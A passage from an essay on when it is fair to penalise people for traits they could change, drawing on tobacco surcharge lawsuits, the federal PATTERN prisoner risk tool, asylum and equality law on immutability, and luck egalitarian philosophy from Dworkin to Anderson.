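The ACA requires employers to make the "full reward" available. In notes published with the 2013 regulation, the agencies wrote that someone who finishes a course on 1 April must also get the discount for January to March, but they left this out of the regulation. In February 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri held in *Plesha v. Ascension Health Alliance* that employers don't owe such refunds. The judge reasoned that the law lists "the absence of a surcharge" separately from a rebate, and that workers have more reason to start a course early if finishing late costs them money. Two weeks earlier, a Texas judge had reached the opposite conclusion in a case against Whole Foods, Bloomberg Law reported in *Ascension Health Beats Tobacco Surcharge Suit as Courts Fracture* (2026).

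In July, courts dismissed the cases against Campbell Soup and Target and the main claim against United Surgical Partners. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the Campbell worker had argued that an employer may not impose any surcharge if its alternative breaks the rules. The court held that he could not bring the case because he had not claimed that he took the course or would have taken it for a refund.

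Other employers have done less well. Shortly after those rulings, a Missouri court allowed another case to proceed. An Ohio judge twice refused to dismiss a suit against Goodyear (Law360, *Goodyear Can't Get Redo On Toss Bid In Nicotine Fee Suit*). A hospice company agreed to pay $800,000 to settle a suit over a $600 annual tobacco surcharge (Law360, *Hospice Co. Strikes $800K Deal In Tobacco Surcharge Case*), and 7-Eleven settled a suit over a $720 annual surcharge (Law360, *7-Eleven Reaches Deal To End Worker's Tobacco Fee Suit*).

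On 26 August 2026, the Departments of Labor, HHS and the Treasury announced that for now they would not penalise employers who refuse to refund earlier payments (*FAQs about Affordable Care Act and Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act*, 2026). Workers can still sue, and four federal appeals courts have cases pending. Groom Law Group expects rulings in 2027.

One of these appeals, against PepsiCo, could affect who gets an alternative. The ERISA Industry Committee (2026), which represents about 100 large employers, argues that the 2013 regulation went beyond the ACA, which mentions alternatives only for people with a medical reason. The committee points out that the PepsiCo worker never claimed to have such a reason, such as nicotine addiction. In 2001, the agencies had used addiction as an example of a medical condition. If that argument succeeds, many smokers might still qualify,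 but they could have to show that they are addicted, whereas now they only have to ask.

The committee also objects that a smoker can take the course, avoid the surcharge and carry on smoking. This is true, and she can do it every year. But her employer couldn't tell her apart from a smoker who wants to quit and fails, and if the regulation required smokers to quit to avoid the surcharge, both would have to pay it.

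### Whether the money changes behaviour

The best evidence on wellness programmes comes from the Illinois Workplace Wellness Study, an experiment at a university. For *What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do*, Jones, Molitor and Reif (2020) randomly chose which employees could join a programme and what financial incentives they got. Of 4,834 employees, 3,300 could join and 1,534 could not (Physician's Weekly, 2020). Over 56% of those who could join took part, according to a 2018 conference summary of the paper.

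The people who joined already had lower medical bills and healthier habits in the year before the programme began. This makes a useless programme look effective if an employer simply compares those who join with those who don't. Suppose, with invented figures, that 56 of every 100 employees join and cost $450 a month each in medical care, while the other 44 cost $700. If the programme has no effect, the joiners will still cost $250 less. Random assignment avoids the mistake, because the researchers can compare everyone who could join, whether they did or not, with everyone who couldn't. The average for the first group is

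0.56 × 450 + 0.44 × 700 = 560

and a control group with the same mix of people also averages $560.

Employees in an Illinois workplace wellness programme spent $566 a month on health care and the control group spent $562, according to NBER's *Assessing an Illinois Workplace Wellness Program* (2018). After more than two years, Jones and colleagues found that the programme had increased health screening but had no significant effect on medical spending, productivity or most health behaviours. More employees reported having a regular doctor, but measured health had not improved.

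In their 2018 working paper, Jones, Molitor and Reif suggest that a wellness programme could save an employer money by attracting and keeping employees with low medical costs, even if it makes nobody healthier. Better-paid staff may also receive a disproportionate share of the rewards. *Is It Time to Re-Shift the Research Agenda*, a review of participation in workplace programmes, includes a study of 42,936 employees whose employers offered $400 or $600 for completing a health questionnaire and screening. Take-up was 87–90% among high earners and 60–67% among low earners, although low earners presumably needed the money more.

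The Illinois incentives rewarded taking part, so the study doesn't show what a large tobacco surcharge would do. Smokers do seem to respond to the price of cigarettes. Zhu, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Association of a major tobacco tax increase in California*, linked a $2-a-pack tax rise, which voters approved in 2016, to more quitting. But California also nearly tripled its spending on tobacco prevention, so the tax may not explain all of the increase. A tax also works differently from an insurance surcharge, because someone who cuts down from 20 cigarettes a day to five pays less tax straight away but the same surcharge.

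A smoker can also avoid the surcharge on an individual policy by going without insurance, but she may then lose access to treatment that would help her quit. By 2016, about 513,000 of the more than 9 million people who had signed up through the ACA's insurance exchanges reported smoking, according to *Tobacco use and health insurance literacy among vulnerable populations*. That is at most 6%, compared with about 15% of American adults who smoked in 2015. Some smokers may have stayed uninsured because of the surcharge, while others may have bought a policy and lied about smoking. Poorer smokers may also have had Medicaid, public insurance for people on low incomes, so the gap alone doesn't show how many people the surcharge drove away.

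### When a drug makes weight easier to change

Many people have long treated body weight as a matter of willpower. Drugs such as tirzepatide, sold for weight loss as Zepbound, now help many patients lose far more weight than they had by dieting. A BMI target that was nearly impossible for someone may become "actionable", in the language of recourse, once she has a prescription and a way to pay for it.

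For her, the drug weakens the objection that she has no realistic way to reach the target. It also weakens the case for blaming her for her weight until now, because if a drug that reduces appetite works after years of effort have failed, lack of effort was probably not the main problem.

The drug doesn't help people meet the target if they can't get it. Law360's *Insurance Cos. Score Dismissal Of Zepbound Coverage Case* reports that a federal judge upheld an employer plan's refusal to cover Zepbound for a worker with sleep apnoea. So an employer may be able to reward a low BMI while refusing to pay for the treatment most likely to produce one. The employer would still have to offer the worker an alternative such as walking, but if her doctor recommended a drug that the plan did cover, it could charge her the usual share of the cost.

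Smokers have a stronger claim to help. According to *Smoking, Mental Illness, and Public Health*, the ACA requires most private plans to cover counselling and 90 days of medication, free of charge, for at least two quit attempts a year.

Effective drugs therefore strengthen the case for weight targets only where the employer or insurer also pays for treatment. Even then, the employer or insurer would be pressing people to take a medicine, possibly for years and with side effects, in return for cheaper insurance, and some would reasonably refuse.

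### Who should pay for avoidable risk

As with car insurance, the argument for charging smokers more is that somebody has to pay the extra cost. Tobacco users cost about 30% more to insure, according to a figure the ERISA Industry Committee cites. If a non-smoker costs $6,000 a year, a smoker costs $1,800 more. With 11.6% of adults smoking, a premium that is the same for everyone would be

6,000 × (1 + 0.116 × 0.30) ≈ 6,209

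so each non-smoker would pay about $209 a year towards other people's smoking. The surcharges in the lawsuits, mostly $600 to $780, recover less than half of the extra $1,800. The legal maximum of about $3,000 would go well beyond it, and an employer could defend a charge that high only as a way to make people quit.

Some smokers could avoid smoking more easily than others. *Massachusetts Medicaid members that smoked in 2008* reports that smoking is more common among people who are poor, have less education, or have a disability or mental illness. It puts the rate at 29.8% among adults under 65 on Medicaid and 14.0% among people with private insurance. Poverty doesn't make quitting impossible, but a smoker with depression and night shifts may have to try much harder than a colleague with neither. For this reason, the economist John Roemer would compare smokers only with others in similar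 circumstances. A flat insurance surcharge on smokers ignores these differences. It also takes a larger share of a poorer worker's income: $750 is 2.5% of a $30,000 salary but 0.5% of a $150,000 salary.

The employers' own brief notes that counselling and medication can more than double a smoker's chance of quitting. That makes it easier to defend charging someone who turns down free and manageable help than charging someone who accepts it and fails. But smokers can only accept help that they know about and can get, and *Smoking, Mental Illness, and Public Health* reports that some insurers neither advertise the free treatment nor provide it.

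## Prisoners and refugees: what the law says a person can be expected to change

An American employer that charges smokers more must offer them another way to avoid the charge. For federal prisoners, Congress went further and made what can change part of how officials assess them. The First Step Act of 2018 told the Justice Department to build a system to estimate how likely each prisoner is to reoffend. According to the official text on GovInfo, the system must reassess that risk periodically, using factors including those that "can reasonably be expected to change while in prison".

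The word "include" leaves room for facts that no prisoner can change, such as his offence. A stricter related section, which Justia reproduces, requires the department to check every year that the assessment rests on changeable indicators, and it mentions no other kind. Under *18 USCS § 3632*, prisoners at every risk level must also have "a meaningful opportunity to reduce their classification".

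### How PATTERN adds up the points

The resulting tool, PATTERN (Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs), adds up points for fifteen features. It makes two forecasts for the three years after release. The general forecast covers any new arrest, except for most traffic offences, or return to federal prison. The violent forecast covers arrests for violence. Men and women have separate scales. The table shows the points for a man's general forecast, from score sheets that NACDL, an association of criminal defence lawyers, publishes.

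| Feature | Points |
|---|---|
| Age | under 26: 35; 26 to 29: 28; 30 to 40: 21; 41 to 50: 14; 51 to 60: 7; over 60: 0 |
| Criminal history | 0 to 40 |
| Violent current offence | 5 |
| Sex offender under federal law | 2 |
| Past escapes | 0 to 9, by seriousness and date |
| Past violence | 0 to 7, by seriousness and date |
| Misconduct in prison (four features, one scored only for women) | 0 to 9 |
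| Refusing to pay restitution or family support | 2 |
| Education | working towards a school diploma −1; diploma or equivalent −2 |
| Drug treatment | non-residential −2; residential −4; no treatment needed −6 |
| Programmes completed | one −3; two or three −6; four to ten −9; eleven or more −12 |
| Work courses completed | one −1; two or more −2 |

A man with 5 points or fewer is in the minimum category, one with 6 to 39 is in the low category, one with 40 to 54 is in the medium, and one with 55 or more is in the high. The violent forecast has its own scale, and the worse of the two categories counts. Some efforts to change lower a man's score less than never having had the problem would. For example, completing residential drug treatment takes off four points, while never having had a drug problem takes off six.

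The U.S. Department of Justice's *The First Step Act of 2018* (2020) classifies eleven of the features as dynamic, meaning that they can change with programmes or the prisoner's behaviour. It classifies the other four as static: age, criminal history, a violent current offence and sex offender status. Yet age is the only feature certain to change. Past violence and escapes are classified as dynamic, although nobody can undo them. Their points fall only with time, so a serious act of violence counts for seven points in the first five years and two after fifteen. In the vocabulary of recourse, age and past violence are both mutable but not actionable. *Federal Prisons* (2026), by GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, also describes age at assessment as unchangeable, but notes that a prisoner's score may fall as he gets older.

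The category affects how soon a prisoner can leave. GAO explains that eligible prisoners earn 10 days of credit for every 30 days, or 15 if they are in the minimum or low category and their risk has not risen over two assessments. They can use the credits to move earlier to a halfway house or home confinement, or to start supervised release earlier. Prisoners in the medium or high category must also petition the warden before using them. Convictions for many violent and sexual offences, and for some drug offences, make a prisoner ineligible.

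Prisoners have not always received the credits they earned. A GAO audit quoted in BOP Reform's *Following the Law Is Not Decarceration* (2026) examined 29,934 people who had enough credit to move to a halfway house or home confinement in the last nine months of 2024. The Federal Bureau of Prisons had not applied all the credits that 21,190 of them (71%) had earned. In September the bureau (2026) announced a new office to oversee the credits.

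### How far effort can take a man of 24

Suppose that a man of 24 starts a long sentence for fraud. He has enough earlier convictions for 16 points, a drug problem and no school diploma, but no record of violence, escape or misconduct. On arrival he scores

35 + 16 = 51

which puts him in the medium category. The table shows what effort and age would do to his general score. His violent forecast never puts him in a worse category.

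| His situation | Score | Category |
|---|---|---|
| On arrival, aged 24 | 51 | medium |
| Diploma, three programmes, one work course and non-residential drug treatment | 40 | medium |
| The same, aged 26 | 33 | low |
| No courses at all, aged 30 | 37 | low |
| Every deduction open to him, still under 26 | 31 | low |
| Every deduction open to him, aged 41 | 10 | low |
| Every deduction open to him, aged 51 | 3 | minimum |

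A respectable amount of work takes 11 points off his score, leaving him one point short of the low category. Turning 26 then takes off another seven. If he took no courses but stayed out of trouble, he would still reach the low category at 30. Effort can take off at most 20 points, while growing old takes off 35. Good conduct doesn't lower his score, but misconduct and refusing to pay what he owes could raise it by up to 11 points.

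No man under 30 can reach the minimum category, even with a clean record and every deduction on the sheet. At 26 to 29, his lowest possible score is 6 (28 − 22), and the category stops at 5. His surest way to get a score that would shorten his time in prison is to grow older, but he has to do that in prison, while a 24-year-old who is refused a loan can wait at home.

The case for counting age is that the tool is meant to predict, and it would presumably predict less well without it. The department dropped two other factors, a person's age at first arrest or conviction and whether he had surrendered voluntarily, because both might carry racial bias, and it accepted a loss of about one percent in predictive accuracy. But it kept current age, which can add more points than any factor except criminal history.

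Another defence of treating people differently by age is that everyone who lives long enough passes through every age. The US Supreme Court relied on this argument in a 1976 case about compulsory retirement for police officers, when it declined to give age the constitutional protection it gives race. The argument works well for car insurance, because people buy it for most of their lives and young drivers who pay more now will pay less later. It works badly for a man who serves his only sentence at 24, because he never gets the benefit of being older.

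Effort also depends on what the prison offers. GAO found that few people were able to complete programmes, and that the prison service lacked accurate data on participation and waiting lists. By its count, only ten of the 48 approved programmes and one of the 73 other approved activities lower the score. A prisoner can earn credits without attending anything, because the prison service awards them for being willing and available. This protects people in prisons with no places on courses, but they still miss the reduction in score that comes from completing certain courses.

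### Who changed category, and who started further back

When GAO reported in January 2026, the latest official review was the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024). It covers 40,293 people who left federal prison in the year to September 2019. The prison service was not yet using PATTERN then, so the researchers used old records to work out what each person would have scored at the first and last assessments.

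On the general forecast, 30.5% of men moved to a lower category, 66.5% stayed in the same one and 3.0% moved to a higher one. The figures for women were 29.2%, 67.3% and 3.5%. Men's general scores fell by 7.5 points on average, and ageing accounted for 2.4 of those points, or 32%. Ageing accounted for 47% of the fall in men's violent scores, 17% of the fall in women's general scores and 7% of the fall in women's violent scores. Points for old violence, escapes and misconduct also fade, so effort does not explain all of the remaining fall. Of the group, 45% had finished none of the programmes that count, and 7% had finished eleven or more.

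Among men whose category fell, 35.5% were back in prison or under arrest at some point in the next three years, compared with 47.4% of men whose category stayed the same. This doesn't prove that the programmes worked, since the men who finish courses might have stayed out of trouble anyway.

The next table gives the review's results on the general forecast for men, by race. "Wrongly rated" is the share of men with no new arrest or return to prison whom the tool had put in the medium or high category. The last column compares men with the same score.

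| Group | Medium or high at last assessment | Wrongly rated | Actual risk compared with white men |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 38.0% | 19% | – |
| Black | 59.1% | 41% | 6.6 points lower |
| Hispanic | 39.2% | 23% | 4.3 points lower |
| Asian | 26.0% | 12% | 9.3 points lower |
| Native American | 65.3% | 41% | 12.5 points higher |

PATTERN therefore overestimated the general risk of Black men relative to white men, and the error had grown since earlier reviews. The violent forecast instead underestimated Black men's relative risk, as they were 4.9 points more likely to have a new arrest for violence than white men with the same score.

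Black men's risk ratings fell more during their sentences. The share rated minimum or low risk on the general forecast rose from 26.6% to 40.9%, compared with a rise from 54.5% to 62.0% among white men. But Black men started with much higher ratings, largely because of features that no course can change. They were younger on average, and only 12.1% were in the lowest band for criminal history, compared with 33.2% of white men.

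Criminal history partly reflects whom the police arrest and the courts convict. The outcome that PATTERN predicts also partly reflects policing, because it counts arrests whether or not a conviction follows. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, argued in comments on the tool that nobody can settle whether it is fair until the department addresses its definition of reoffending and bias in the inputs. If police arrest Black men more readily than white men for the same conduct, the general forecast overestimates Black men's risk by more than the researchers measured. The department has been trying to obtain conviction data to use instead of arrest data.

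### From what people can change to what they may keep

The phrase "reasonably be expected to change" can express a prediction about what prisoners will do or a judgement about what anyone may fairly ask of them. The First Step Act does not distinguish these two meanings, but asylum law does.

The United States can grant asylum to people who fear persecution because of their race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a "particular social group". Congress did not define that last term. The definition comes from *Matter of Acosta* (1985), a decision by the Board of Immigration Appeals, which hears appeals from immigration judges. Acosta had worked for a taxi collective in El Salvador. According to Quimbee's summary of the case, guerrillas who wanted to disrupt transport in San Salvador had threatened him repeatedly, and some of his colleagues had been beaten or had died.

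The Board of Immigration Appeals reasoned that the other four grounds all concern things that people can't or shouldn't have to change, and it read "social group" in the same way. *In re C-A-* restated the test in 2006, requiring members to share a trait that they "either cannot change, or should not be required to change" because their identity or conscience depends on it.

Evidence can show whether a person "cannot change" a characteristic, but whether they "should not be required to change" it depends on what they are entitled to keep. A man might escape his persecutors by learning another religion's prayers in a week and reciting them in public. Under the test, it doesn't matter how easy he would find this, because nobody has the right to demand it of him.

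The Board ruled against Acosta, holding that the drivers could avoid the danger by changing jobs or joining the guerrillas' work stoppages, and that refugee law doesn't guarantee anyone the job of their choice. A religious believer can often avoid danger by complying too, so the ability to avoid danger can't alone explain the result. The Board ranked faith above a livelihood. Many people would agree with that ranking in general, but a driver who refuses to take orders from armed men may also be acting on his conscience.

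The test also covers past experiences, since nobody can undo them. *In re C-A-* gives former military leadership as an example of an experience that can define a group. But in the same decision the Board made social visibility an important consideration, and rejected a claim by a man who had informed on Colombia's Cali drug cartel. He could not undo what he had done, but few people knew that a group of such informants existed.

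In 2009 a federal appeals court relied on immutability alone in the case of Benitez Ramos, who had left a Salvadoran gang. He could stop being a former member only by rejoining it. A violent past raises a prisoner's PATTERN score, whereas a past in a violent gang could support this man's claim, because the court asked what he could change and left the question of blame to other rules. (The government could still refuse him protection if he had committed serious crimes himself.)

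### The same move in constitutional law

American constitutional law first focused on whether people could change a trait and whether they were to blame for it. Sharron Frontiero, an Air Force lieutenant, sued because the military automatically gave married men extra benefits for their wives, while a married woman had to prove that her husband depended on her for over half of his support. In *Frontiero v. Richardson* (1973), eight of the nine Supreme Court justices sided with her. Four of them reasoned that sex, like race, is "an immutable characteristic determined solely by the accident of birth", and that legal burdens should bear some relationship to individual responsibility. No fifth justice joined that opinion, but later courts often drew on it.

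This reasoning protects women because they can't help being women. It offers less protection to people who might be able to change but object to being asked. California's Supreme Court faced this problem in a 2008 case about same-sex marriage. It found that it didn't need to decide whether sexual orientation is immutable, and held that the law should not require people to change something so central to their identity to avoid discrimination.

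Canada's Supreme Court drew on *Acosta* in a 1993 refugee case, *Ward*, and used a similar test for equality rights in *Corbiere v. Canada* (1999). The Indian Act let members of the Batchewana band, an Indigenous community in Ontario, vote in band elections only if they lived on the reserve. Canada's constitution forbids discrimination on listed grounds such as race, religion and sex, and judges can add comparable ones. The Court explained that these grounds all involve traits that are either immutable or "changeable only at unacceptable cost to personal identity".

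Living away from the reserve met this test. Many members had left because the reserve had too little land, housing or work, and they could return only with great hardship, if at all. The Court also held that the government has no legitimate interest in expecting people to change such traits to receive equal treatment. It struck down the residence rule but gave Parliament 18 months to replace it.

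### Clarke's objection

Jessica Clarke, an American law professor, rejects both versions of the doctrine in *Against Immutability* (2015). If the law protects people because they can't help a trait, it implies that people with other traits have themselves to blame. Asking which traits are fundamental to identity keeps that judgement and adds another, because judges must decide which parts of a person's life are important enough to protect.

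Clarke's examples are obesity, pregnancy and criminal records. A heavy worker who loses a job over her weight would have to argue either that she can't lose weight or that being heavy is central to who she is. She may believe neither, and just think that her weight has nothing to do with her work. A pregnant woman may have chosen her pregnancy, and it will end within months. A criminal record is permanent, but it usually results from something the person did. Clarke argues that employment discrimination law should instead target unreasonable and systemic bias, whether or not the person could have avoided or changed the trait.

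The best defence of the doctrine is that governments and employers constantly have to treat people differently, often because of what they have done, and the idea of immutability helps to pick out one particular wrong in this treatment. A surcharge on smoking might persuade someone to stop, but a woman can't escape a penalty for being a woman by changing what she does. "Unreasonable bias" is also a vague standard, and judges who apply it would have to rank interests too.

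Courts do not have to rely on immutability alone. The four justices in *Frontiero* also pointed to a long history of discrimination and noted that sex, unlike intelligence, often does not affect a person's ability to contribute. Legislatures can protect other traits without deciding whether people chose them, as Congress did for pregnancy in 1978.

The defence is stronger for asylum, because a person who can stay safe at home by making a change that it is fair to ask for has less need of another country's protection. Its weak point is that the demand for change can come from the people she fears. One of the changes open to Acosta, for example, was to do what the guerrillas wanted.

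This defence gives a good reason to protect people who can't change, but a much weaker reason to deny protection to people who can. Clarke's examples all concern people whom courts might turn away because they can change.

### Religion, marriage and address

Religion passes the two-part test without any inquiry into whether people can choose their beliefs, because nobody should have to give those beliefs up.

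Marriage passes the test for the same reason. Ustun and colleagues left out this argument when they ruled out marriage as something to change. Decision-makers may still be allowed to take marriage into account. The benefits Frontiero wanted were only for married people, and her case left that condition in place. Similarly, a rule against asking a woman to divorce doesn't settle whether a lender may count her husband's income.

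The law usually treats place of residence as something a person can be expected to change, since most people can move and few would say that their postcode is part of who they are. The judges in *Corbiere* stressed that they were not protecting residence in general, and distinguished a band member's decision to live on or off the reserve from ordinary decisions about where to live. Their reasoning would not help a driver in Luton who pays more for insurance because of where she lives, unless she could show a comparable tie to the place.

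The hardest case is a tenant like the mother in Seattle whose credit record put landlords off. If "cannot change" refers to people in general, she fails that part of the test, because tenants move every day. If it refers to her, she might pass, but a court would have to look into her savings, her credit history and the local landlords. The Canadian wording doesn't help her either, because it concerns what a change would do to someone's identity, and her obstacle is money.

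## When a fact about a person counts as a choice

A tenant may be legally free to move, but landlords turn her away because of her credit record. An insurer that sees only her address may assume she chose it. Many people think it matters for fairness whether she did, because they feel they owe less to someone who made a bad choice than to someone who had bad luck. Since the 1980s, a group of philosophers has tried to turn this feeling into a theory called luck egalitarianism. According to *Luck egalitarianism* (Brouwer and Kloeg, 2025), the theory's central claim is that it is unjust for some people to have less than others because of something they neither chose nor were to blame for.

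### Choices, tastes and bad luck

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave the first account in 1981. He distinguished option luck, which is how a person's deliberate gambles turn out, from brute luck, which is how other risks turn out. An investor whose shares fall has bad option luck, and someone hit by a meteorite has bad brute luck. Luck egalitarians usually want society to correct for the effects of brute luck but not option luck.

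Dworkin thought a fair society would compensate a person for a lack of resources but not for her preferences. He counted her physical and mental powers as resources, along with her money, so she would be compensated for weak eyesight but not for expensive tastes. He made an exception for a taste that was a craving she wished she didn't have. But if she regarded a preference as part of who she was, she had to bear its consequences, however she came by it.

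Cohen (1989), in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, argued that Dworkin drew the line between what people are and aren't responsible for in the wrong place. Cohen imagines Paul, who loves photography, which is expensive, and Fred, who loves fishing, which is cheap. On Dworkin's view, there is no reason to help Paul, because he can afford to fish as easily as Fred can. Cohen would subsidise Paul's photography because Paul can't help hating fishing, but he would refuse to help Louis, who deliberately trained himself to need old claret and plovers' eggs.

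Cohen asks whether a person with a disadvantage could have avoided it and whether she could overcome it now. If she could have avoided it, she has no claim to compensation. If she couldn't have avoided it but could overcome it, society should help pay for the effort, but it normally doesn't owe her compensation for the disadvantage itself.

Cohen then tests the idea of identification by imagining a free and harmless therapy that would remove someone's expensive taste. If she accepts, Cohen thinks she should get the therapy, whether she gives the taste up gladly or with regret. He concludes that identifying with a taste matters only as a sign that the person chose it.

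Arneson (1989), in *Equality and Equal Opportunity for Welfare*, makes a similar point with two tribes that receive the same subsidy. One uses peyote in its religious ceremonies and the other uses a cheap cactus drink. If the price of peyote rose sharply, the first tribe could fairly ask for a larger subsidy while still regarding the ceremony as entirely its own. This is a good argument against Dworkin's line, because people often embrace something and still have a fair complaint about what it costs them.

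Control can also mean different things. Arneson points out that being responsible for a preference might mean having controlled how it developed, or being able to change it now with some effort or sacrifice. He thinks no one fully has the first kind of control. He also notes that people who face the same options can differ in how well they understand them, how sensibly they choose and how well they stick to a plan. He thinks opportunities are equal only if the options make up for these differences or if people are responsible for the differences. By that standard, two people who are refused a loan and get the same list of suggested changes may have very unequal opportunities.

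### Roemer's smokers

None of this lets an agency measure how much of a result comes from choice. The economist John Roemer proposed a way to do so, which he explained in a Boston Review essay.

In Roemer's proposal, society first lists the circumstances it regards as beyond a person's control, then sorts people into types with roughly the same circumstances. Roemer attributes differences in behavior within a type to effort. He measures a person's effort by her rank within her type, and wants people with the same rank to get the same result, whatever their type.

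If a society lists age, ethnicity, sex and occupation as the circumstances that affect smoking, then 60-year-old white female professors are one type and 60-year-old Black male steelworkers are another. In Roemer's example, the median professor has smoked for 8 years and the median steelworker for 30. The other figures in the table are invented.

| Share of the type who smoked less | Professors | Steelworkers |
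|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2 years | 20 years |
| 50% | 8 years | 30 years |
| 80% | 20 years | 38 years |

Roemer regards the professor who has smoked for 8 years and the steelworker who has smoked for 30 as equally responsible, so if society pays for the professor's lung cancer treatment, it should also pay for the steelworker's. A professor and a steelworker who have each smoked for 20 years are not equally responsible, because she has smoked longer than 80% of people of her type, while he has smoked longer than only 25% of people of his.

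Roemer uses ranks because people don't choose their type and so shouldn't be held responsible for the habits common among its members. He argues that if every 60-year-old steelworker had smoked for thirty years, none of them would have had a real opportunity not to.

Equal treatment doesn't mean equal spending. Suppose that treatment costs $100,000, and that 2 in 100 of the median professors and 10 in 100 of the median steelworkers fall ill. For every 100 people, society pays

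2 × 100,000 = 200,000

for the professors and

10 × 100,000 = 1,000,000

for the steelworkers.

Roemer (2002) writes the general version as u(C, e, φ), where u is the result that matters, such as health or income, C is a person's circumstances, e is her effort and φ is the policy. The aim is a policy that makes u depend as little as possible on C. Usually no single policy can equalise results at every rank, so Roemer compromises. He finds the type that does worst at each rank and averages these worst results over all the ranks. He then chooses the policy with the highest average, which also rules out making everyone equal by making everyone poor.

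### Moving education across the line

The outcome depends mostly on which facts about a person are listed as circumstances. Suppose the imaginary loan applicant of 58, who left school at sixteen, has smoked for 20 years, and a graduate of the same age has smoked for 10. Half the women of their age left school at sixteen and half are graduates. Society pays the full cost of treatment for anyone whose years of smoking are at or below the median for her type. The table uses invented figures to show what share of each group has smoked for less time than each woman.

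| | Among women who left school at sixteen | Among graduates | Among all women of 58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant, 20 years | 45% | 90% | 67.5% |
| Graduate, 10 years | 20% | 65% | 42.5% |

The last column is the average of the other two, for instance

0.5 × 45 + 0.5 × 90 = 67.5

If society leaves education off the list, all 58-year-old women belong to one type. The graduate is at 42.5% and gets full payment for her treatment, while the applicant is at 67.5% and doesn't. If society adds education to the list, it compares each woman only with others who had the same schooling. Then, although neither woman's smoking history has changed, the applicant is at 45% and gets full payment, while the graduate is at 65% and doesn't.

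Roemer classifies education differently depending on the outcome he is discussing. For smoking, he treats education as a circumstance, because people don't consider how leaving school will affect their chances of smoking. For income, he uses years of education to measure effort. The circumstances he lists there are the parents' education and income, the child's ethnic group, intelligence and number of siblings, and whether one or two parents raised the child. Both classifications are sensible, but a programmer who has to give education a single label must choose one.

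In Boston Review, Roemer says he has no theory of what people actually control. He proposes that each society make its own list of factors beyond a person's control, and he expects the United States to choose a shorter list than Sweden. He calls the proposal political rather than metaphysical. Roemer (2009), in *How to Equalize Opportunities*, adds that nobody needs to solve the problem of free will first.

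This is an advantage because a parliament can vote on a list of circumstances but can't settle questions about free will by voting. However, a majority that would have to pay for a longer list has a reason to keep it short. When economists use the method to measure inequality, the public no longer makes the decision. In the version that Roemer (2024) sets out in *Epistemological Issues in the Theory of Equality of Opportunity*, the researcher identifies which circumstances are important.

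Whatever society leaves off its list of circumstances counts as effort, including bad luck. A steelworker who started smoking again after his wife died looks less responsible than his colleagues. Society could add bereavement to the list, and Roemer would add a biological tendency to nicotine addiction if doctors could measure it. But six circumstances with three categories each already make 3⁶ = 729 types, and a seventh would make 2,187. With a long enough list, each person would be the only member of their type and would have no one to be ranked against.

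### A carer who cannot move for work

Suppose a woman lives in a district with few jobs and looks after her father, who has dementia. She turns down a job 200 miles away. A model that scores her on employment and address will mark her down for both.

The carer controls where she lives in the plainest sense, since she could pack tonight. Cohen says an action can be hard because it is difficult or because it is costly. Writing a cheque for £500 is easy but costly, whereas carrying a friend to the airport on a bicycle is extremely difficult but costs nothing to someone who enjoys the challenge and has the day free. Moving would be fairly easy for the carer but terribly costly. A recourse program that marks her address as actionable captures how easy the move is, but it will miss the cost unless someone includes her father in the cost function.

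Dworkin's test of identification also works against her, at least if an agency applies it only to her decision. She doesn't wish to be rid of her devotion to her father, as she might with a craving, so the more wholeheartedly she cares for him, the more her lost wages look like the price of her own ambitions.

The political philosopher Serena Olsaretti offers an account that suits the carer better. She argues that a choice is not voluntary if a person makes it because they have no acceptable alternative. In one of her examples, a woman is free to leave her city but stays because she would die in the surrounding desert, so she doesn't stay voluntarily. In another, a woman lives behind an electric fence and couldn't get out, but she stays voluntarily because she has everything she wants and has never wished to leave.

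If the carer stays because nobody else would look after her father, her choice isn't voluntary, and an agency can't justify her low income by pointing to that choice. But Olsaretti's account depends on a standard for what is acceptable. The carer might do well in the city while her father suffered, so the standard has to cover what she owes him as well as what she needs. The account also depends on her motive. A neighbour with an equally ill father might stay mainly because she loves the village, and no record would show the difference. To apply the test, the agency would have to ask both women why they stayed and decide whether to believe them.

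In *Health Care and Responsibility* (2019), the moral philosopher T. M. Scanlon starts with three kinds of reason people want to have choices. Choosing can help a person get what she wants, if the conditions for choosing are good. It can give an outcome meaning, as when she picks a present herself. And when other people are allowed to decide something for themselves, denying her the decision can mark her as incompetent.

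Scanlon then asks whether others have given people good enough opportunities. In a case that Voorhoeve (2007) discusses in *Scanlon on substantive responsibility*, officials must move hazardous material to a safe place. They choose a careful route, warn the residents and tell them to stay indoors. A man who goes out to watch and falls ill has no complaint against them, according to Scanlon, because they did enough to protect him. His choice matters mainly because being able to stay indoors was a good protection. According to *Scanlon on Responsibility and the Value of Choice* (2013), the value of choice explains both why people should get certain opportunities and why others may sometimes let them bear the results.

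For the carer, the answer depends on what the agency and the wider society have done. If her father could have a place at a good day centre, or if the agency would pay to move them both, her claim is weaker when she refuses. If she has only the legal right to leave, that choice is worth very little to her, and society can't use it as an excuse. The agency can find out most of this by looking at local services, without questioning her about her feelings.

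Scanlon also notes that people can have reason not to want a choice because of the meaning that choosing would give to the outcome. The carer may reasonably prefer that nobody ask her to weigh her father against a salary, so a letter that lists moving among her options could hurt her even if she is free to ignore it.

Scanlon's account also has the uncomfortable result that, if the officials' warnings were good enough, a resident who happened not to hear them has no complaint either, although she never chose to take the risk. It leaves open how good the warnings must be. Still, it seems the most usable of these accounts for a public agency, because an agency can check and improve the opportunities it offers much more easily than it can find out why someone stayed at home.

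### Anderson's objection

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson coined the name "luck egalitarianism" in 1999 to attack the view. In one of her examples, a driver causes a crash by making an illegal turn, and the ambulance crew leave him to die when they learn that he was at fault and uninsured. If people must bear all the results of their choices, he has no claim to treatment. Anderson also argued that the view abandons people who give up paid work to care for relatives, because it can treat their poverty as something they chose.

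Anderson also objects to how the people who do get help are treated. To separate the unlucky from the irresponsible, officials have to judge how well each person has run her life, which Anderson considers intrusive and demeaning. She imagines a state equality board sending out cheques with letters telling people that they qualify because they are untalented or because others find them unattractive. According to Brouwer and Kloeg, Jonathan Wolff raised a related worry about unemployed people, who would have to prove that they had failed to find work even when others had no difficulty. Anderson would instead guarantee everyone the capabilities they need to live as equal citizens, whatever choices they have made.

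Some luck egalitarians accept the harsh results. Others combine the view with other values, such as respect, or revise it to require public insurance, so that the crew would treat the driver no matter what he had done.
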